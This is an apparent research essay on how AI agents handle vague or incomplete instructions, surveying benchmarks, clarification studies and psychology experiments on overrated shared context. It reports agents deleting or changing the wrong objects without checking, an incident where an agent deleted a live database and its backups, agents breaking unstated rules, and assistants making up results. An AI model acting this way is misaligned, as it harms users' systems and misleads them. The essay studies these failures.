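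A model trained on human choices might be more useful as one component of an agent than as the agent itself. It could estimate the probabilities in the Bayesian calculation for the log-file request, and a second model, trained to follow instructions, could decide what to do. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement on vague instructions.

It would probably help only with shared defaults. Binz and colleagues gave models details about each participant, including age, gender, nationality, education and answers to questionnaires, to see whether this improved predictions of that person's responses. The effect was practically nothing, ranging from −0.02 to 0.02. If knowing a user's age and education barely helps predict which key they will press in an experiment, it is unlikely to help predict how many months of logs the company's auditors want.

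## Testing what models do when an instruction leaves something out

Researchers don't need to measure an agent's similarity to the brain to test whether it can recover the intent behind an incomplete instruction. They take a complete task with a checkable result, remove a detail from the instruction, and still judge the agent by the original result.

For the log-file agent, the complete instruction might be "Delete the logs on the test server that are more than twelve months old, and leave the backup folder alone." The incomplete version just says to delete the "old" logs. The researchers still know the intended cut-off, so they can inspect the server afterwards to see whether the agent deleted the right files. The agent may have inferred the cut-off, found it in a company policy, asked the user, refused, or guessed and deleted the wrong files. A lucky guess and a good inference look the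 same in a single run, so it helps to repeat each test.

When instructions are complete, an agent that needs every detail spelled out can score as well as one with a good sense of what people leave unsaid, so success on them can't measure that sense. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five models, and the two that did best on complete instructions did worst on average when the instructions had gaps.

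### Unclear goals and unstated rules

Huang and colleagues started with 48 tasks, such as writing a sales report or setting the permissions on a folder. They wrote six incomplete versions of each, in which the goal, the context (practical information, such as which data source to use) or the rules were either vague or missing. They ran five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, in each of four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work. The study included 20,160 runs in total.

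The researchers scored whether the agent finished the original task (completion) separately from whether it followed the original rules, including any it hadn't seen (compliance).

| What was unclear | Completion | Compliance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal, vague | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal, missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, vague | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
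| Context, missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules, vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Rules, missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An unclear goal cut completion by 57 percentage points, averaged over the versions where the goal was vague and those where it was missing. One of the original tasks was to count the lines in a file, and the version without a goal gave only the file's location and some restrictions. A colleague who received that message would ask what to do with the file. Some agents did ask, but the researchers didn't reply, so those runs usually counted as incomplete. Part of the drop in completion therefore reflects good behaviour.

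Unclear rules hardly affected completion but cut compliance by an average of 73 points. When the rules were missing, no run both finished the task and kept to them. The missing-rules versions also nudged agents towards the forbidden material, so these failures aren't quite evidence of carelessness. In a scheduling task, the original instruction banned the agent from opening protected profiles. The version without the ban told it to use any "readiness or validation material that appears useful", and the description of the profile tool no longer said that the contents were private, so an agent that opened the profile was following its instructions.

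The result still matters to users because they can't tell from the finished work that they forgot to state a rule. If the log-file user forgets to say that the backup folder is off limits, the agent may clear it and report that the job is done.

Success was also inconsistent. DeepSeek's V4 Flash had the highest average on incomplete instructions, but it succeeded in at least one of three attempts 40 per cent of the time and in all three only 11 per cent. A user who had seen it handle an incomplete instruction once could not rely on it to do so again.

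### Acting on the wrong target

The test closest to the log-file example is UnderspecBench, which Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. It has 69 families of server-administration and software-maintenance tasks, including one about shortening how long a system keeps its debug logs. The researchers based each family on a documented incident or on the known behaviour of a tool. They also cite a 2026 case at the company PocketOS, where an agent that was reportedly working on a test copy of a system deleted the live database that customers relied on, along with its backups.

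Each family has 32 wordings of one request. They vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target, and whether the action affects a contained area or a shared, live system. The vaguer wordings use phrases such as "the old one", which could refer to several objects. The correct action is the same for all 32 wordings. A program compares the system before and after each run to see whether the agent changed the wrong object or did more than necessary. A run is a safe success only if the agent did what the user intended and nothing else.

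Ji and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek V4 in five combinations of model and harness. The agents acted in 48 to 83 per cent of runs, depending on the combination. In the rest, they asked, refused or stopped. They changed the wrong thing or did too much in 56 to 68 per cent of the runs where they acted, or 27 to 46 per cent of all runs.

| Change in the instruction | Runs in which the agent acted | Safe successes among those runs |
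|---|---|---|
| Action: fully stated → vaguest | 72% → 59% | 51% → 29% |
| Target: named exactly → vaguest | 71% → 60% | 68% → 9% |
| Setting: contained → shared or live | 66% → 64% | 42% → 43% |

Vague targets caused by far the most damage. Agents tended to pick a plausible object nearby and act on it without checking. They did ask more often as the target became vaguer, perhaps because a missing target suggests an obvious question, such as which of three folders the user means.

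The models hardly reacted to the stakes. Most administrators would presumably take more care with a live system than with a test one, though Ji and colleagues did not give the tasks to people. The best models available by late 2026 were stronger than the ones tested and may be more careful.

### What research agents can fill in

Some omissions do much less harm than others. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the web and write long reports with citations. To learn what users leave out, they collected questions that three junior researchers had reworded after an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first. The most common additions were limits on scope such as a place or period (45 per cent), technical terms (37 per cent) and preferences about the answer (33 per cent).

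The researchers then removed the same kinds of information from benchmark questions and scored the answers against what the original questions required. These are the average scores, out of 1, on a benchmark called ResearchQA:

| Agent | Complete question | No preferences | No scope | No technical terms | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
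| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.33 |

Removing preferences mattered least, changing average scores by less than 0.03 on two of the three benchmarks. The result on the third, ResearchQA, is uncertain because only 27 of its questions contained any preferences.

Details of the same kind can also differ in how easily an agent recovers them. One question concerned a drug for "moderate-to-severe" atopic dermatitis, a skin disease. Without those words, DR Tulu still discussed moderate and severe cases, and its score stayed at 1.0. People usually take the drug for more serious cases, so the severity was easy to supply. Another question was about using tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, nothing in the question pointed to tonsils, and the agent wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs. Its score fell from 0.83 to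 0.42.

The share of citations that supported the agents' claims didn't change significantly. A report can therefore be properly sourced and still answer a question the user didn't ask, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

### Ten samples that agree on the wrong reading

An agent could try to detect a vague instruction by answering it several times. If the answers differ, the instruction probably has more than one reading and the agent should ask for clarification. Several coding tools work this way. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) shows that the method misses many of the cases that matter.

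The researchers used vague, incomplete and contradictory versions of 378 short programming tasks from the MBPP+ benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers ran the programs to compare their behaviour. For 50 to 73 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten programs behaved identically. For 23 to 55 per cent of the tasks, all ten behaved identically and were wrong.

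Ten samples are also too few to rule out another reading. If a model chose a second reading one time in ten, all ten samples would miss it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. More generally, to be confident at level 1 − δ that other readings have a combined probability of at most ε, a model needs about

k = log δ / log(1 − ε)

samples that all agree. For 95 per cent confidence that the other readings together have a probability below 1 per cent, k is about 300. At that rate, running the 378 tasks once with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost about $391, compared with $13 for ten samples each.

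Even 300 samples would show only what the model might do, not what the user meant. In one original task, the program had to return the largest value in a list of mixed items. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote a program that returned the largest number, but the tests required the largest whole number. Many people would probably have made the same choice. Always picking the most common reading may be the best way to guess, but an agent that does so never disagrees with itself, so it gets no warning that the instruction left something out.

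Richter and Papadakis also simulated conversations in which GPT-4.1-mini asked a question whenever its programs disagreed. The share of vague tasks it solved rose from 36 to 51 per cent, well short of the 76 per cent it solved with the original descriptions. On 23 per cent of the vague tasks, it gave a wrong answer without asking anything.

### People and models with the same instructions

None of these benchmarks tested people on the same incomplete tasks, so they can't show whether the agents failed where a person would have succeeded. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) includes a human comparison, from a game of building with coloured blocks. A typical instruction is to stack three blue blocks and then put "two blocks" to the left of the stack, with no colour given. An earlier study found that people assume, unprompted, that the colour stays the same.

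Models already share that default assumption. When it was always right for a given speaker, GPT-5.1 followed it 98 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 92 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 89 per cent.

With a second, less reliable speaker, the usual assumption about what her instructions left out was right only four times in twelve. The builder could learn this from seeing the correct structure after each attempt. In one version of the game, a correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and each question deducted 5. If the builder guesses right with probability p, guessing scores 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points on average. Asking and then building correctly scores 5, so asking is better whenever p is below 0.75. Once a builder knows how reliable each speaker is, the best policy is to ask the unreliable one about all twelve gaps and the reliable one about none.

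| Model | Questions to the reliable speaker | Questions to the unreliable speaker | Structures built correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89% |

Gemini treated both speakers as unreliable and GPT treated both as reliable. But when Bila and colleagues had the models rate their confidence instead, GPT and Gemini gave clearly lower ratings with the unreliable speaker. Both models therefore distinguished between the speakers but didn't use the difference to decide when to ask.

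People adapted more to the speaker's reliability. The half of participants who asked any questions did so on 37 per cent of trials with the unreliable speaker and 28 per cent with the reliable one, although nobody answered their questions. The comparison is rough because people lost no points by asking and gained nothing from it.

A single default about blocks is a small sample of what people take for granted. But the models failed at the fourth link in the chain, acting on a default or asking when the default won't do, and it isn't clear that more human-like concepts would have helped. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) compares models with people in a game about identifying colour grids. According to Bila and colleagues' summary, current models are still poor at judging when they need clarification.

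### Asking, looking things up and stating assumptions

Asking the user for the missing details has the best evidence. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed one or two details from tasks that agents could usually complete, then gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated user. The user knew the missing details but answered only questions about them. The table shows how often each model succeeded at least once in three attempts on tasks that use several software tools.

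| Model | One detail missing | The same, with asking | Two details missing | The same, with asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 74% | 39% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 71% | 44% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 68% | 40% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 76% | 36% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53% | 63% | 39% | 66% |

Choosing a better model helped much less than asking did. With two details missing, the best and worst models were 8 points apart without asking, while asking added 27 to 42 points. But all five models date from around the same time, so the table doesn't show how much a new generation would improve.

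Agents can only benefit from asking if they notice that something is missing. Huang and colleagues estimated what replies would have been worth by giving every run in which the agent asked the success rate of the same agent on the complete task. If C is 1 when the agent asked and 0 otherwise, J is 1 when it succeeded and 0 otherwise, and F is its success rate with complete instructions, the estimate for a run is

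(1 − C)J + CF

This is optimistic, because it assumes that one question restores everything. The estimated gain was still only 3 points when the rules were missing, compared with 24 when the goal was. An agent can tell that it has no goal, but nothing in the request shows it that a rule is missing. When the goal was vague, the gain was only 7 points, which suggests that agents overlook vague wording more easily than a missing goal. Pu and colleagues likewise found that replacing a detail with a phrase such as "the file" could lead agents to confidently make a wrong assumption, while deleting the detail could make them realise that they should ask. The word "old" in the log-file request is vague in the same way.

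The harness also affects whether agents ask. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32 per cent of UnderspecBench runs in OpenAI's own harness and in 11 per cent in another. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because OpenAI's harness offers asking as an explicit action. The model was the same in both harnesses, so its concepts can't explain the difference.

Looking things up helps only if the answer is available, so it can't recover a decision that exists only in the user's head. In AM-Bench, agents with unclear context processed about 62 per cent more text than agents with complete instructions but succeeded far less often. When questions were vague, the research agents also searched more widely, and relied less on the user's wording and more on what they had learned in training.

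Stating an assumption doesn't by itself make an answer better. In three of the four types of incomplete question that Wen and colleagues tested, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers that gave no sign the agent had noticed the gap. The agents may have stated assumptions mainly on the harder questions, so this doesn't show that stating them causes harm. A stated assumption lets the reader of a report spot a mistake and correct it, but it helps little if an agent states it only after acting on it, for example by deleting files.

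### Training a model to ask

Telling a model to ask when it is unsure often isn't enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted this way either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Training can improve on this. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a trained agent that asked for clarification on 86 per cent of vague instructions. Across vague and complete instructions, its decision whether to ask was correct 84 per cent of the time.

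Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, provide the most informative experiment, because they separated better questions from better guesses. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and turned the rest into a request for an image. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, could question a simulated user who knew the full description. The model then wrote its own description, and its reward was

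hidden details recovered / details hidden

The model had 32 separate conversations for each request, and training strengthened whatever it had done in those that scored above the average for that request. Asking a question that uncovered something new earned an advantage, but guessing a detail from the request did not, because a detail the model could guess would tend to turn up in all 32 conversations.

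| Condition | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 14.8% of hidden details | 13.6% |
| One question for each hidden detail | 27.7% | 78.2% |

Training hardly changed what the model could infer on its own, and both versions asked the same number of questions, so nearly all the improvement came from asking better ones. When the trained model could decide when to stop asking, it tended to stop too soon and recovered less of the missing information.

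The researchers then tested both versions with 76 people over 456 rounds. Each person looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image, and answered the model's questions for as long as they liked. With the trained version, the questions and answers were longer, but people answered an average of 2.8 questions per round instead of 4.9, and rounds took 440 seconds instead of 534. The resulting images were also closer to the photograph.

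These people could always answer because they had the photograph in front of them. Someone who wants old logs deleted, however, may never have thought about how old a log must be. *Asking What Matters* (2026) treats this as a separate problem in software work, and examines which missing information affects success and which questions users can answer.

### Which gaps human-like concepts could fill

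Human-like concepts could supply shared defaults but not private context, and none of these benchmarks separates the two. Pu and colleagues come fairly close. They ran agents on each incomplete task several times and called the missing detail benign if the agents reliably inferred it, divergent if results varied, and outcome-critical if every attempt failed. Among 215 incomplete versions of office tasks, the missing detail was benign in 15, divergent in 54 and outcome-critical in 146.

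The trials do not establish that two thirds of missing details are private, because the researchers deliberately favoured details that seemed important and hard to guess. A more fundamental problem is that the trials measured what agents can infer, not what people can. A detail that every agent misses might be private, or it might be obvious to any office worker but not to the models.

For some of the examples, the experiments themselves indicate where the gap belongs. For the rest, sorting them takes judgement.

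| What the instruction left out | Probable kind of gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The colour of the next blocks | Shared default, which models already have | People and models both made the inference |
| That the skin disease is moderate or severe | Shared default, which the agent already has | The agent supplied it unprompted |
| That the bleeding follows tonsil surgery | Private context | Judgement: nothing in the question suggests it |
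| That the user wants a line count | Private context | Judgement: a file has many possible uses |
| That only whole numbers count | Private context | Judgement: the usual reading is different |
| Which of several old objects to delete | Mostly private context | Judgement: several objects fit the words |
| That a live system calls for more care | Shared default, which agents don't act on | Judgement: no human comparison |

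Of these failures, the one in the last row is the one that greater similarity to people might most plausibly fix. But the agents may understand that a live system is riskier and still not act on it, much as the models in the block game noticed that the speaker was unreliable but didn't change when they asked questions.

There are too few examples to estimate how common each kind of gap is in real requests, and they depend too much on what researchers chose to remove. Researchers could give the same incomplete tasks to competent people who don't know the missing facts, and see which details they fill in correctly. Human-like concepts might help with the details that people fill in correctly and agents don't.

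## Testing whether people assume too much shared context

The log-file user also has to decide how much to spell out. Writing "delete the logs on the test server that are more than twelve months old" takes more effort than "delete the old log files", and the extra effort is wasted if the agent would have done the right thing anyway. So the user has to judge what the agent will understand from the short version. Psychologists have studied how well people make this judgement about each other, and the results give some reason to worry about agents that seem familiar.

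### Speakers who overrate their own clarity

Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, had speakers say ambiguous sentences aloud and try to convey one meaning. Schonwald, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, reports that the study used 40 pairs of speakers and listeners and 16 sentences, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", in which either Angela or the man could have the gun. The speakers knew in advance that the sentences were ambiguous, but they still expected listeners to understand them more often than listeners did.

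Listeners chose the wrong meaning 39 per cent of the time, and were as confident when wrong as when right. Schonwald writes that speakers had failed in 46 per cent of the cases where they thought they had succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with an overall failure rate of 39 per cent. The numbers make more sense if speakers thought they had succeeded in 46 per cent of the cases where the listener misunderstood, and thought they had failed in 12 per cent of the cases where the listener understood. On that reading, speakers thought listeners had understood about 72 of every 100 sentences, when listeners had understood 61.

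In a second experiment, other people who knew the intended meaning heard recordings of the sentences and judged what the listeners had understood. These overhearers did not systematically overestimate the listeners' understanding, so knowing the intended meaning is not enough to create the illusion. Keysar suspects that the mental effort of speaking makes it hard to notice how a sentence sounds to someone else. If the same is true of writing instructions, a colleague who reads the log-file request before it goes to the agent may judge its clarity better than the person who wrote it.

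### Closeness can raise confidence faster than understanding

Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010), in *The closeness-communication bias*, found that this problem can grow when the listener thinks like the speaker, although a user might expect it to shrink.

In Savitsky and colleagues' first experiment, 48 students each directed a friend and a stranger, in either order, in moving objects around a grid of 16 slots. The director could not see into five of the slots, and the follower knew this. When the director said "the mouse", the follower could see both a computer mouse visible to the director and a toy mouse in a hidden slot. Followers looked at the hidden object about equally often with friends (63 per cent) and strangers (65 per cent). But they were slower to correct themselves with friends, and they picked up the hidden object in 24 per cent of trials with a friend, compared with 15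 per cent with a stranger. Savitsky and colleagues think that people keep track of a stranger's perspective because they know they must, and make less effort to do so with a friend.

The other experiments looked at speakers. In one, 24 married couples, together for an average of 14 years, took turns saying phrases such as "What have you been up to?" Each phrase had four possible meanings, which for this one ranged from friendly interest to suspicion of an affair. The speaker's spouse and two strangers, all facing away, guessed which meaning the speaker intended. Speakers were more confident that their spouse had understood (6.3 on a scale from 0 to 10) than that the strangers had (5.0), and listeners were also more confident when the speaker was their spouse. But spouses were not significantly more accurate than strangers. In a similar experiment with 60 students, friends were slightly more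 accurate than strangers, but by much less than the speakers expected.

The experiment included too few couples to rule out that spouses understand each other a little better. The speakers also couldn't rephrase anything, and the listeners couldn't ask questions. Savitsky and colleagues accept that closeness can help within a familiar domain, as with a chef and sous-chef who can communicate with a raised eyebrow. Problems arise when people assume that this understanding will carry over to another domain. An agent that has cleared the logs on one server a dozen times may need as little instruction there as the sous-chef does in the kitchen, but it will need more on a server with different rules. The bias also seems to start early. The University of Konstanz's *Closeness-communication bias* describes a game like the one with the mouse, in which children chose more objects that their partner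 couldn't see when the partner was their caregiver than when it was a stranger.

*Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (Ren, Grant and Keysar, 2026) comes closer to the question of similarity, because it varied how alike two languages were rather than how well people knew each other. Listeners heard 12 recorded sentences, such as "What time is it?", and read a translation of each. They then chose which of four things the speaker meant, for example "I want to leave" or "I'm flirting with you". Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

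| Listeners' native language | Language they heard | Answers they thought were right | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | Spanish | 80% | 40% |
| Italian | Northern Jiangsu Chinese | 54% | 26% |
| Mandarin | Northern Jiangsu Chinese | 83% | 30% |
| Mandarin | Spanish | 77% | 32% |
| Spanish | Spanish | 89% | 42% |

For the Italians, a similar language raised understanding by 14 percentage points, but it raised how often they thought they had understood by 26 points. It made the Mandarin speakers more confident without improving their understanding. Ren, Grant and Keysar conclude that closeness creates overestimation by raising confidence. That is plausible, but feeling confident in an answer is so nearly the same as thinking it is right that their analysis can't show much about the cause.

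The bottom row counts most against the claim about brains. These listeners had human brains and the same native language as the speaker, yet they missed more than half of the intended meanings. Perhaps nobody could have done much better with a single sentence and no context, but an agent told only to "delete the old log files" is in much the same position.

A simple calculation shows how misplaced confidence could make a better agent worse for its user. Let c be the effort of stating a detail, L the cost of a wrong guess, and p̂ the user's belief about how often the agent guesses correctly. A sensible user leaves the detail out when

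(1 − p̂) × L < c

Suppose, for illustration, that the effort of stating a detail, c, is 1 and the loss from a wrong guess, L, is 10. If an agent guesses correctly 80 per cent of the time and the user knows this, the user expects an average loss of 2 from leaving the detail out, so states it for an effort of 1. A more human-like agent guesses correctly 85 per cent of the time, but its user believes the figure is 95 per cent. This user expects an average loss of only 0.5, so leaves the detail out and actually loses 1.5 on average, which is 50 per cent more than the first user's 1 even though the agent guesses better.

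### How people and models check that they understand each other

Outside the laboratory, people catch many misunderstandings as they talk. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan called this process grounding in 1991. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes the moves involved, which are called grounding acts. One person presents something, and the other accepts it or asks for clarification. If either of them spots a misunderstanding, they repair it. For example, if a user tells an agent to "delete the old log files", the agent might ask whether that means files older than a month, the user might correct that to a year, and the agent might confirm the new cut-off before deleting anything.

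Clark and Brennan argued that people keep communicating until they understand each other well enough for the purpose at hand, with as little joint effort as possible. Sending a short, provisional message and letting the listener ask questions often takes less work than composing a perfect one. Giving vague instructions is therefore a reasonable habit, and not just carelessness, when the listener asks about anything unclear, but it is risky when the listener doesn't.

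Language models used to be poor at establishing common ground. In 2024, Omar Shaikh and colleagues found that models produced far fewer grounding acts than people and tended to carry on as if common ground already existed, according to a summary in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Assistants now ask clarifying questions more often, and Zheng and colleagues cite products from OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. But more questions don't necessarily mean more common ground, and Poelitz and colleagues built their test to distinguish the two.

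Forty people each worked with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, on puzzles that neither partner could solve alone. The helper could see a target pattern of four pieces, and the worker had 24 similar-looking pieces to build it from. In half of the pairs, the helper could also see the worker's progress. Each pair did four puzzles with the same pieces in new arrangements, which gave them a chance to develop shorthand and improve.

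Pairs solved significantly more puzzles when the helper could see the work, but they did not get more accurate with practice. In earlier studies, human pairs talked more when they lost the shared view, to compensate. But when GPT-4.1 was the worker, both its requests for clarification and the human helper's repairs became rarer without the shared view. In one exchange with the model as helper, the person asked whether a piece was right. The model replied that it couldn't see the person's progress and went on to the next piece. Some people adapted to the model by using the ID numbers it had given the pieces, but the model kept using its own long descriptions.

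Only ten people took part in each combination of role and view, the study itself included no human pairs, and newer models may be much better at establishing common ground. The benefit of seeing the work seems more likely to last, because it doesn't depend on anyone thinking to ask. A log-file agent could provide a shared view by listing the files it is about to delete. *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 16 designers, developers and other practitioners, reports that some developers already do something similar. Teams had models restate their assumptions or summarise the state of a task, so that people could see what the model had taken in.

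### Feeling understood and getting the right result

Agents that ask clarifying questions recover more of what the user left out, but Zheng and colleagues found that the questions also affect how carefully people check the result. They had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or buying a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. The researchers assembled the assistant's answers from paragraphs that language models had generated in advance. Each person saw one correct answer and two that each broke a stated requirement. For example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock personally, respect that preference, and then recommend a plan that took two weeks when the lock had to be installed within one.

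| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| How well the assistant understood what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers that people accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers that people accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, although they didn't trust the assistant more in general. They were partly right to feel understood, since the assistant had followed their preferences. But that feeling was unrelated to whether the rest of the answer was right.

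People accepted more of both the correct and the faulty answers when they were asked questions, but the table does not show that they became worse at telling the two apart. The gap in acceptance between correct and faulty answers was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them. Acceptance was higher with questions partly because the assistant chose preferences at random for people who hadn't answered any, which gave them more reason to request changes unrelated to the error. When Zheng and colleagues looked only at the paragraph containing the error, acceptance rose from 57 to 66 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

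The comparison among people who did answer questions is more convincing. They accepted 72 per cent of faulty paragraphs on topics the assistant had asked about, and 59 per cent of those on topics it hadn't. They also named the error less often when it concerned a topic they had discussed. The questions may have made those topics feel settled, or people may have been pleased to see their preferences reflected. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. In the log-file case, the user might tell the agent to leave the backup folder alone, then answer a question about how far back to keep the logs. A plan that correctly keeps twelve months of logs could distract the user from noticing the backup folder on the list of files to delete.

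Questions can still be worth asking if they improve the answers, even though users then accept more of the faulty ones. At the rates in the table, users accept 39 of every 100 faulty answers without questions and 52 with them, so they accept fewer mistakes overall if asking cuts the number of faulty answers by more than a quarter. In the tests by Pu and colleagues, asking cut Claude Opus 4.5's failures by more than two thirds when two details were missing. But asking about preferences would do little to prevent the kind of error Zheng and colleagues planted, because the assistant broke a requirement the user had already stated.

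### Inferring what else a model can do

Users can also be wrong about what an assistant has access to. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) examined 11,429 conversations about Python programming from 2023 and 2024. In 450 of them, the user's request relied on something the assistant couldn't do, such as opening a web page, running code or remembering an earlier session. Some of those users may only have been testing it. The assistant explicitly refused in a minority of these conversations, and sometimes it made up a result, which would have left any mistaken belief intact. Many assistants now have these abilities, but availability varies between products and settings. The log-file user could easily assume that the agent has read the company's retention policy when the agent has no access to it.

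Most users learn what a model can do by trying it. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalization function" for how people judge, after seeing a model answer one question, how likely it is to answer another correctly. To measure it, they asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different one, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

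For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. To find pairs where they did, the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, on the responses as they came in. The model predicted that people would revise their estimate 46 per cent of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32 per cent of the time after a right one.

These beliefs matter because people decide what to use a model for. If h(x | f) is the share of a model's use that people devote to question x, and t(x) is 1 when the model answers it correctly and 0 otherwise, its success in practice is

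Σ h(x | f) × t(x)

A more capable model has t = 1 on more questions, but its successes can also lead people to use it for questions it can't answer. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. If people correctly conclude that the first model is good only for arithmetic and use it only for that, it will always be right. If they conclude that the second can do all mathematics and use it equally for all three subjects, it will be right two thirds of the time, even though it can answer everything the first can.

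Their evidence that this happens with real models is thinner than the argument. They scored eight models using the formula

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, b is the person's belief that the answer would be correct, and α sets how much a wrong answer matters. They then divided by the highest score the model could have reached. GPT-4 scored best of the eight when right and wrong answers counted equally (0.569). It scored worst when α was 99, which represents a user who relies on a model only if at least 99 per cent sure of it.

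But the scores at that setting ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. With α so high, the score is almost entirely people's average doubt about the questions a model got wrong, so GPT-4 gained almost nothing from making fewer mistakes. The beliefs also came from BERT's predictions, not from people deciding what to use each model for. The result suggests that people doubted GPT-4 no more than weaker models, and perhaps slightly less, on the questions each model got wrong.

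Llama-2, a 2023 model, worked out where one player ended up after a series of swaps in a football team, then got a nearly identical question about another player wrong. It also answered a question about saving and spending in economics but failed at basic arithmetic. People who saw the successes became more confident about the questions it went on to fail. Their inference would usually be sound about a person, since someone who understands economics can normally add up. If a model's abilities went together as people's do, the inferences people make about each other would work for models too. This is probably the best argument that human-like behaviour would help users, but a high brain score does not guarantee that a model has a human-like pattern of abilities.

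### Whether strange mistakes put people off

Current models still fail at some tasks people find easy, such as counting mugs. If users judged difficulty for a model by what is difficult for people, these failures should reduce their confidence more than failures on hard tasks. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 American adults.

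Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and saw it make one, three or five errors. For some people the errors were all on the simplest diagrams, and for others they were all on the most complex ones. Participants could then bid to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. The best strategy is therefore to bid what using the tool is worth to you, which is 30 cents if you expect a 60 per cent chance of success and don't mind the risk.

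People bid less after seeing more errors, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Those who saw errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who saw errors on hard ones bid 25. This difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of about three cents, as large as that of seeing three errors instead of one. On a questionnaire, errors on easy diagrams also lowered people's expectations of how useful AI would be slightly more than errors on hard ones did. Errors on easy diagrams may therefore put people off a little more, but clearly not as much as the researchers had expected.

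The bids showed no sign of overconfidence either. Taken at face value, they imply that people expected success rates of 54, 48 and 42 per cent after watching the tool succeed 90, 70 and 50 per cent of the time. Participants now had to write the requests themselves, so they may have doubted their own ability as well as the tool's, and some may have disliked the risk. Either way, people who have to pay for a wrong guess and have just watched a tool fail may be much more careful than someone typing a quick request to an agent that has worked well for months.

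Anthis and colleagues suggest that reliance depends on whether a tool's abilities match users' expectations and how clearly users can see the limits of those abilities. People rely on a calculator without hesitation, though it is nothing like a person, because they know what it can do. The errors in the experiment were also easy to learn, because they were all at one end of the scale and participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty. Vafa and colleagues, by contrast, gave people a single answer to go on. An agent's mistakes therefore have to be learnable, though not necessarily human-like, for users to predict when it will fail.

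### Whether a human-like agent gets vaguer instructions

None of these experiments measured how much detail users put into their requests after being told that a model was brain-like. The idea that similarity gives users a false sense of shared context is therefore partly an inference from how people treat friends, spouses and speakers of related languages. The inference could fail because most users know that an agent wasn't there for past events that a spouse could reasonably be expected to remember.

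A direct test would give everyone the same agent and the same server to clean up, and vary only how the agent is described. Some people would read that it processes language much as a human brain does, others that it is the most advanced model available, and the rest would read nothing about it. The second description is a control, because any praise might raise expectations. Researchers would count the details in each request and ask people how likely the agent was to succeed. If people in the first group gave fewer details or expected more success than the others, but got no better results, the label would be misleading them. A separate version could vary the agent's manner, which ordinary users are much more likely to notice than a claim about brains.

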